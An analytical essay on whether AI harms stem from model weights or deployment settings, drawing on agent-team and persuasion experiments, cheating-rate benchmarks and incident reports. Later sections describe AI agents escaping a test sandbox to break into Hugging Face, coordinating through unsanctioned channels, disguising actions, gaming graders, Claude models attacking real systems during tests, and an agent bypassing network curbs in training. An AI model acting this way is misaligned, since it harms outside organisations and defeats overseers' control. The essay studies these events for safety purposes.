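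They also note that some safety-critical industries aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while attempts to get around a language model's safeguards can succeed tens of percent of the time. They say the use determines whether a rate is acceptable. Such a rate may matter little in a program that suggests recipes, but nobody could decide whether it does without knowing both the rate and the use.

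### A poison before anyone drinks it

One argument against the view that hazards exist only in use is based on *dispositions*, properties that consist in what a thing would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because of how its molecules hold together. A poison is toxic even while sealed on a shelf. By the same reasoning, a model that would carry out a cyberattack if given tools and a target is dangerous before anyone provides them, because its weights are already such that it would produce the outputs for the attack.

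A comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar argument. The commenter points out that if a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard, the same rod would make the car just as safe had the standard never existed. Using the rod without a standard might be foolish, since nobody would know whether it was strong enough, but its strength does not depend on what anyone knows.

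Toxicity is relative. Chocolate can poison a dog in amounts that do a person no harm, and even water kills in large enough quantities. But this is a weak objection, because toxicologists account for it by stating the dose, the species and how the substance enters the body. Testers can do much the same for a model by stating its tools, its instructions and how many attempts it gets, then measuring how often it completes an attack.

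A better reply is that some dispositions depend on things outside their bearer. A key loses its power to open a door when the owner changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same. A model's power to help with fraud may be more like the key's than a poison's. If email filters improve, the model becomes less dangerous even though its weights haven't changed. Poisons also do mostly one thing, whereas the ability to find a security flaw helps people repair systems as well as attack them. Calling a model "hazardous" is therefore incomplete without naming the setting.

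I think this reply succeeds against the word "hazardous" but leaves the main point of the argument standing.

Whether a key would open a given lock depends only on the key's shape, which a locksmith can study without visiting the door. Similarly, a model's weights determine which outputs it would give to which inputs, and the setting determines what those outputs lead to. The definition Kroll and colleagues use also allows a hazard to exist before any harm occurs. An agent that can exploit a flaw is in a hazardous state when it runs in an environment with that flaw, even before it escapes. They attribute that state to the whole system, but the agent's ability is part of it.

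In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that safety in systems that go on learning includes a different kind of disposition, remaining open to later correction. They argue that a system can lose this openness while its visible performance stays good. A model with fixed weights does not change in this way during use, but its developer may train it further, and good behaviour today would not show whether that training will work.

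### Why determinism doesn't settle the matter

Either part of the claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose OpenAI had run its July evaluation with recorded seeds on software that produces bit-identical results on every run. The agent could still have broken out, and a second run would have repeated the break-in step by step if the outside world had responded the same way. In the opposite case, a model with truly random noise added to its logits runs in a sealed room where nobody reads the output. It would fail every practical test of determinism, but its output would affect no one.

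Harm and chance also come apart in ordinary technology:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Same result every time** | A calculator adding up a shopping bill | A faulty update that crashes every computer that loads it |
| **Result varies by chance** | A music player shuffling songs | A cosmic ray flipping a bit in an aircraft's controls |

The faulty update is a real case that Kroll and colleagues describe. In 2024, badly formatted data for a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. They also mention the FDIV bug in Intel's Pentium processor, which gave wrong results for some divisions. An affected chip calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, and gave the same wrong answer every time.

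*Managing the Stochastic* (2025) links safety to determinism more closely. It treats a language model's range of possible outputs as probabilistic and unsafe, and surrounds the model with a deterministic layer that enforces safety rules. Such a layer can be very useful, but mainly because people can write down its rules and check them. If a rule is wrong, the layer will repeat the error on every request the rule covers. Repeatable errors can even be worse than random ones. McDermid and colleagues warn of *common mode failures*, in which systems that share a design fail in the same way at the same time. If ten backup systems run identical software on identical inputs, they may all fail together, in which case the extra copies give no protection.

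### Causing a harm and answering for it

The claim may appeal partly because "consequence" can mean either an effect or a penalty. DeBardeleben mostly uses it to mean a penalty. A scientist who hides a failed check may lose a job or a reputation, and knows this beforehand. An AI agent that does the same has no job or reputation to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the penalties fall on the people and organisations around it. In this sense consequences arise only within institutions, because only people and institutions can impose them, but this doesn't show that the damage arises only there.

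DeBardeleben separates alignment, which shapes what the model does, from liability, which gives companies a reason to prevent and repair harm. A well-aligned model is not accountable to anyone, and a company's liability does not deter the model at the moment it acts. For agents that can change important systems, DeBardeleben therefore wants independent checks before an action takes effect, so that the process proposing the action is not the only one approving it.

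Blame can also fall on someone far from the cause. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call the driver a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame when a larger system fails. The driver had a duty to watch the road, so the charge had some basis. But people who only supervise a machine tend to lose attention, which the system's designers could have foreseen, and convicting a driver does not make the software better at recognising cyclists.

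Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models partly because it would make responsibility simple. Companies would be liable only if a model's safety guarantees failed. They wrote in 2024 that responsibility for misuse is much messier, since the developer, the host and the criminal may all have contributed. In 2026 they argued that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do.

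A court can order a company to pay for a model's break-in without deciding how much the model itself contributed or whether another model would have attempted it. To find out whether another model would have, someone has to put a different model in the same setting and compare what happens.

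## Experiments that vary the model or the setting

Researchers can compare different models in the same setting to test whether harm depends only on how people use them, in which case swapping models would make no difference. They can also keep one model and change its instructions, its tools, or the people and agents it deals with, to test whether harm depends only on the weights.

A difference in results is easier to interpret than the lack of one. If researchers ran an experiment only in a test environment that no agent can escape, the results would wrongly suggest that the choice of agent never matters. Researchers also have to repeat each combination of agent and environment many times, because results vary between runs.

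### One agent or nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had a single agent and a team of nine each write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested each program on another 100 records, 28 of them sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

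The agents had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost. Treating $n$ of the 100 patients costs $4{,}000n + 500(100-n)$ dollars, so a total of $100,000 pays for only 14 treatments, enough for half of the sepsis cases at best. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that their program caught.

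In the team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who could not message one another. A second task had the same structure. There, the agents built a program that recommends 50 out of 90 news articles, and the articles that attracted the most views were mostly misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated both tasks with five Anthropic models, usually about 30 times per combination. The table gives the change in the average safety score, in percentage points, when a team replaced the single agent:

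| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, lost the most on one task and the least on the other, which no one could have predicted from tests of single agents.

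All nine agents ran on the same model as the single agent, but the team had more agents, each programmer had a narrower assignment, and little information passed between them. The experiment shows that the way people organise agents matters, but because these three things changed together, it doesn't show how much of the loss came from the number of agents alone.

To look for the cause, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and record whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call the cause *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that agents keep to their own part of the work and leave problems with the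 whole to others. Sonnet 4.6 knew each run's final result when it read the transcripts, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and to make one programmer safety lead, with the power to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents with every model, without any change to the models' weights.

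"Less safe" has a narrow meaning in these results. A program that treated everyone would score perfectly on safety but cost four times the target, and a team that missed more patients usually saved money. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard because they think it reflects what a fully informed, well-aligned decision-maker would do.

### Agents with different users

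The nine agents at least had a common goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource. They compared such teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four environments. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another:

| Shared resource | What the percentage measures | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
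|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, relative to the best feasible plan | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth environment, which involved group food orders and bookings, one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

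Each comparison used the same model for the team and the coordinator, but the coordinator received every user's request, so the two setups differed in what each agent knew as well as in the number of agents. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues partly separated these effects. Some patients gave all the facts that made their case urgent in one call, and others gave them over two to five calls. With GPT-5.6-sol, the team trailed the coordinator by 4 points when the facts came together and by 36 when they were scattered, so scattered information seems to explain most of that model's gap. With Opus 5, the gap was 12 points in one condition and 14 in the other.

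Opus 5's agents often had the facts but failed to act on them. They tended to book the urgent patient on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment to make room. Adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, which was higher than the coordinator's rate, though the coordinator had worked without these instructions. One instruction was not to substitute anything for an urgent patient's same-day visit.

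Food orders and bookings went wrong partly because of timing. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But when the agent placed the order, the request was in its context, the text it was working from, in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with a rule in the ordering software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of the repeated runs succeeded. But 46% succeeded by chance when the failed runs were repeated without the rule, so the rule accounts for only about 27 percentage points.

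### When people are part of the setting

Two experiments suggest that chatbots' political persuasiveness depends heavily on the kind of conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

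The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of covert argument. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

This comparison isolates the effect of the setting only if the chatbots ran on the same weights. The study's abstract contrasts a "custom-built" chatbot with an "unmodified" one, which is consistent with one model given different instructions but does not establish it. The chatbots also differed in how much they argued. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, so its small effect could mean that covert argument is weak or that few people brought the topic up. Either way, the estimated danger in ordinary use is the same, because a real chatbot would also have to wait for users to raise the topic.

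In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems beat world championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds. The experts then practised with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at key moments. They still lost to the AI when it replied at full speed, but tied with it when it had to reply as slowly and briefly as a human. Much of the AI's advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly, and a website could limit the speed and length of replies without retraining the model.

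Other evidence suggests that how much people's political opinions change depends on the model as well as the setting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

People can also narrow the differences between models. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how accurately people alone, models alone, and people using a model answered test questions. In some cases people with a model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Two models that were far apart when tested alone could be much closer once people used them. Predictions of how well people and models would do together on a question, based on how well each did alone, had a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the actual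 results, which accounts for roughly 30% to 40% of the variation between questions. A company that chooses a model by its test score may therefore gain more or less than the score suggests, depending on its staff.

### Different models in the same scenarios

The widest differences between models come from tests of cheating, or reward hacking. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates included:

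| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest. The exact ratio is uncertain because a rate as low as 0.8% can rest on very few cases, such as one instance of cheating in 125 runs. But chance could not plausibly explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the table.

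If the rest of the setting was the same, the result is strong evidence that a model's own properties matter. An agent's behaviour can also depend on the software that runs it and on how long it may reason before it acts, so differences in these could explain some of the gap between models. Gray Swan's explanation points to the model. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company argues that a model rewarded in training for passing a check can learn to pass it without doing the task. Such a habit is in the weights before any customer uses the model.

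*CheatBench* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also finds large differences between models, using ten categories of task that include mathematics and coding. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, and 75% or more for versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often in this test as in Gray Swan's, which shows that a cheating rate depends on the tasks as well as the model. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating.

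Each of these tests needs a definition of cheating. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model checks each run for such actions and may miss some, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. The ranking of models could also change if some hide their cheating better than others.

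The ranking of the models also depends on the behaviour being measured. In *Worse Together*, agents that shared a computing budget could stop each other's jobs. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, so someone who cares only about total output might prefer the models that interfere, though a person whose job was stopped would not. A Claude model judged whether the agents had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

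### Why neither side has a fixed share

Since both the model and the setting matter, it is tempting to ask what share of a harm each one causes. Often there is no single answer. Suppose the online shop can use Model A or Model B for its refund agent, and can either have staff approve each refund or let the agent pay directly. In this invented example, the number of wrong refunds per 1,000 requests is:

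| | Staff approve refunds | Agent pays directly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 2 | 10 |
| **Model B** | 4 | 60 |

The shop starts with Model A and staff approval. It then changes both the model and the approval process, and wrong refunds rise from 2 to 60. How much of the increase is due to the model?

- If the shop introduces direct payment first, errors rise by 8, from 2 to 10. Switching to Model B then adds 50. The model seems responsible for 86% of the increase.
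- If the shop switches to Model B first, errors rise by 2, from 2 to 4. Introducing direct payment then adds 56. The model seems responsible for 3%.

Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the model and the setting *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. If the two effects simply added up, Model B with direct payment would make 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 errors. The other 48 occur only when the shop makes both changes:

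$$60 - 10 - 4 + 2 = 48$$

Using ratios does not solve the problem, because direct payment multiplies Model A's errors by five and Model B's by fifteen. The shop could average the results of changing the model first and changing the setting first, which would assign 26 errors to the model and 32 to the setting. But this average is a convention for dividing the total, and the split would change if the shop started from another model or another way of approving refunds.

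The shop can decide what to change without knowing these shares. With Model B and direct payment in place, going back to Model A would prevent 50 errors, restoring staff approval would prevent 56, and doing both would prevent 58. Once the shop has made one change, adding the other would therefore prevent few more errors. It can compare these figures with the cost of each change.

Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis results have the same pattern. Moving from one agent to nine lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by about 1 point and Mythos Preview's by about 59, so the effect of using a team can't be stated without specifying the model.

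The effect can even reverse from one model to another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and through three *scaffolds*, which are programs that organise calls to a model. One of these, map-reduce, splits a prompt into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the replies. On questions that test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. The average of these two changes is a gain of 1 point, which is far from the result for either model.

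Across 60,112 scored answers, Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure can be small even when scaffolds matter, because opposite effects cancel out. It would also be different with other models or scaffolds.

Some of the effect also came from how Gringras measured safety. Map-reduce often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before the copies of the model saw them. Switching questions between multiple-choice and open form, and changing the scoring method to match, was enough to shift scores by about 5 to 20 points. Changing the setting can therefore change what a test measures, even when it doesn't make the model more or less likely to harm anyone.

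### What simulated settings cannot show

The sepsis patients, the clinic and the computing budget were all simulated, so these experiments measured behaviour that could lead to harm rather than actual harm. In a real hospital, doctors might notice that a triage program was missing sepsis cases and refuse to use it, or they might trust it too much.

The simulations also cannot show how often agents will face such situations, because the researchers made the clinic full and the budget too small. Cheating tests have the same limit. *CheatBench* warns that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities planted for it. Gray Swan argues that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If an agent met twenty a day and cheated independently in 0.8% of them, it would cheat at least once on about 15% of days, since 1 − 0.992^20 ≈ 0.15. At 62.8%, it would almost certainly cheat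 every day. Twenty is an assumption, and researchers would have to measure the real number in workplaces.

A remedy that works in a simulation may not be available outside it. Srinivasan and colleagues could appoint a safety lead because they controlled the whole team. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents belonging to different people meet in a shared workspace, there may be nobody to appoint one.

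Persuasion research comes closer to ordinary life because it involves real people. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants gave real money to charity, and the AI raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers. But the researchers had arranged those conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. This is weaker evidence than measuring AI's influence and finding none, since a covert campaign might succeed without anyone tracing it to AI. The eight-week trial is more informative because people raised the topic themselves, though it covered only one economic policy.

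Time and computation limit how many combinations researchers can test. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once in every arrangement of agents would use about 5.4 billion tokens and take about 370 hours if done one run at a time. Testing several models many times would multiply both figures. Most combinations of model and setting will therefore go untested before people use them, and the interactions found so far make it risky to fill the gaps by averaging existing results.

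## Recorded harms, after release and before it

Simulations cannot show which harms AI causes in the real world, so several organisations collect reports of actual incidents. The AI Incident Database catalogues failures so that others can learn from them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor, and AIAAIC is a third collection.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 incidents involving children. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They included an incident if AI played a real part in it, if it affected at least one person under 18, and if the report was detailed enough to classify. For each incident they recorded the kind of harm and one main failure, the one most directly involved:

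| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Largest category within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, including oversight and product design | 779 | 58.5% | Breaking the norms of the setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22.3% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 14.7% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4.4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

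On these figures, the model was the main failure in about one incident in seven, and deployment or misuse in about four in five. Because the figures count only one main failure per incident, they don't show how much the model contributed to each. This limits how strongly they support the view that consequences arise in use.

At a school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as unreliable performance, although they consider the error ordinary and blame its severity on the lack of a human check before police responded. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. This counts as malicious use, although the app did not restrict such images of real children. Each harm required both a system that produced the output and people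 who acted on it. Similarly, in the earlier refund example, 48 of the 60 errors occurred only when the shop combined the worse model with direct payment, so neither can be singled out as the main failure.

The line between model failures and deployment failures is also debatable. The deployment group includes 146 incidents in which people relied too much on a system or its design made it seem misleadingly human, but a companion chatbot's human-like manner may come partly from its training. If all 146 counted as model failures, the model's share would rise from 14.7% to 25.7%. The group also includes Snap's chatbot My AI, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Snap chose to put the chatbot in an app popular with children, but a different model in the same app might have declined to discuss those topics.

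Two coders independently classified a random sample of 150 incidents and often disagreed. Their agreement on the main failure was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual standard for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat these results as provisional. Some of the hardest distinctions, such as the one between malicious and merely improper use, fall within one group, so the group totals may be more reliable than the counts for single categories.

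### Harms that never reach a collection

These collections include only incidents that have become public, for example through a news report, a lawsuit or a regulator's announcement. Jiao and colleagues warn that this favours sudden, visible harms over slow, private ones, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. Their counts of reported incidents therefore cannot show how often children who use AI are harmed.

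The same selection makes harm after release more likely to be recorded. Users can complain about a public product and journalists can try it, while a failure in a company's internal test may be recorded only in the company's logs. Children also seldom encounter unreleased systems, so a study of incidents involving children could find little harm before release, even if such harm were common elsewhere.

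The share of recorded harms that occurred before release is poor evidence of how common such harm is, because harms before and after release may become public at different rates. Suppose that 900 harms occur after release and 100 before it. If 10% of the harms after release become public, but only 1% of those before release do, a collection of the public cases will contain 90 from after release and 1 from before. Harm before release would seem to make up about 1% of the total, when it makes up 10%. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A single well-documented case can still show that harm does occur before release.

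### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. In each task, an agent receives a known weakness in a program and must retrieve a secret text, called a flag, to prove that it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

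METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this isolation failed. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in that internal service. They then ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained access to credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also exploited one other outside service. They continued to break into OpenAI's own research systems until July 19, but OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*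 (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the attack and published this disclosure on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test and learned that its agents were responsible.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. In its first announcement, updated on July 28, OpenAI (2026) said that it had never intended to release the research model. The main source of the harm was therefore a model that no customer had used or was going to use.

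### What the agents wanted and what caused the attack

The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. METR concluded in August that they seemed more interested in how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up their message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they expected a grader to read their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so they searched for information about the grader.

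OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as METR's investigation, still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. But OpenAI agrees that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. Its version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so these agents could have submitted it and passed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

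People also disagree about what the incident shows about AI safety. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Komaitis (2026) warned in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* that a debate about alignment and containment could miss the most important lesson. The evidence published since then shows that both the setting and the model contributed to the incident.

The test conditions made agents more likely to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have no solution. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had a lot of time, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up.

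OpenAI staff missed several warnings. In late May, one team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in the same test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

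OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. The weights stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that the setting mattered. It also shows that a model can be more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands, because developers remove safeguards to test it.

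Other findings point to the model. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that, during the run, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task and shared information through channels they were not supposed to use. Training had rewarded some of the probing. The agents therefore probably already tended to behave this way before the July test.

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% joined in. Others read the board and declined, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Nearly all the agents ran on the same weights, but each had its own task and had read different messages. Sampling alone can also lead two copies of a model to make different choices.

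These findings have limits. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves. The roughly 1,300 records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In about 7% of the records, an agent had disguised some of what it was doing, although all the cases that METR found were small and obvious.

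### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into an outside organisation's real systems.

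The tests came from an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines were connected to the internet while the instructions told Claude that they were not. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target, and at first it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. The six runs affected three organisations:

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
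|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials from a company and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

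The internal research model, the newest of the three, was the only one that stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions. Each model had a different task and found different evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

The incidents also illustrate the selection problem. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July. Anthropic quickly reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents might never have entered any public collection if Anthropic had not searched its logs and disclosed the results.

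SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth case in a batch of records that the first review had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system during a test.

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, cites two alignment problems as causes, along with operational security. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence in ways that let it keep believing its target is simulated. The other is a willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. The company also says its own instructions contributed, because they gave Claude false information about the internet connection.

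The UK AI Security Institute had already reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. This time the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a mistaken connection could not explain the actions.

To see whether training could produce such behaviour, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that it could pass by cheating, then placed it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. In these simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack systems belonging to its developer and to other companies. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

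Unlike the real incidents, this experiment keeps the setting the same and changes only the weights. It supports the view that a model can have a tendency to attack outside systems before anyone deploys it. It does not show that the same kind of training caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects that flawed exercises contributed, but does not regard them as the only cause.

### Consequences during training

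All the incidents at Anthropic and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during tests. Consequences can arise earlier, during training, when a developer repeatedly runs the current version of the model on exercises, scores the results and adjusts the weights. If the exercises involve software tools, the unfinished model can act through those tools.

OpenAI's agents had started using Hugging Face's systems without permission two months before the July break-in. On May 13, an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed credentials to look for a file on Hugging Face. On May 26, other agents used such credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the break-in, and it seems to have done little damage.

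A later training incident led OpenAI to pause training of its strongest models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report at length, an agent had to find information about the writer of a blog post on September 20. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to another company's public chatbot. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions.

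A monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after someone acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. This pause was separate from an earlier one, announced in August as part of the response to the Hugging Face incident.

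OpenAI abandoned the affected model, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty changes the weights only after the agent has acted, so it can make the agent less likely to repeat the behaviour but cannot undo the first attempt.

Training restarted on October 1, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on stored web pages, without access to the live internet. The agent's questions to the chatbot probably harmed nobody, but because of them OpenAI lost over a week of work on its most advanced models and changed how it trains them.

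Unlike the break-in, this effect depended on people's decisions. OpenAI's staff judged that the questions the agent sent revealed a serious weakness, and they stopped the work. Useful effects can arise in the same way. After the July incident, OpenAI used agents to search its training environments for security flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that remained connected, and that OpenAI passed the findings to the companies that make the software. Fixing those flaws can protect other users of the same software, including people who have never used an OpenAI model.

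### Is a test environment an institutional system?

These cases refute the claim if it means that a model does no harm until its developer releases it to the public. Some of the models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, were already on sale, but the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was not, and OpenAI says it never would have been. The harm also occurred during OpenAI's own test, so the safeguards and contracts that come with a public product played no part in it.

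Someone could still defend the claim by counting a test as an institutional system. There is a good case for this, since a company designs the test, decides which safeguards to remove and chooses who will respond to an alert. At OpenAI, staff saw early signs of trouble and let the test continue. In Anthropic's case, two organisations misunderstood each other about an internet connection. Both are institutional failures in the ordinary sense, and better procedures might have prevented the harm without any change to the weights.

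The difficulty is the word "embed", which suggests that people connect a model to the systems it affects. Whether they did so varies from case to case:

| Case | Connection the testers intended | How the model reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, August | Internet access | Through the access it had been given |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | None | Through a connection left open by mistake |
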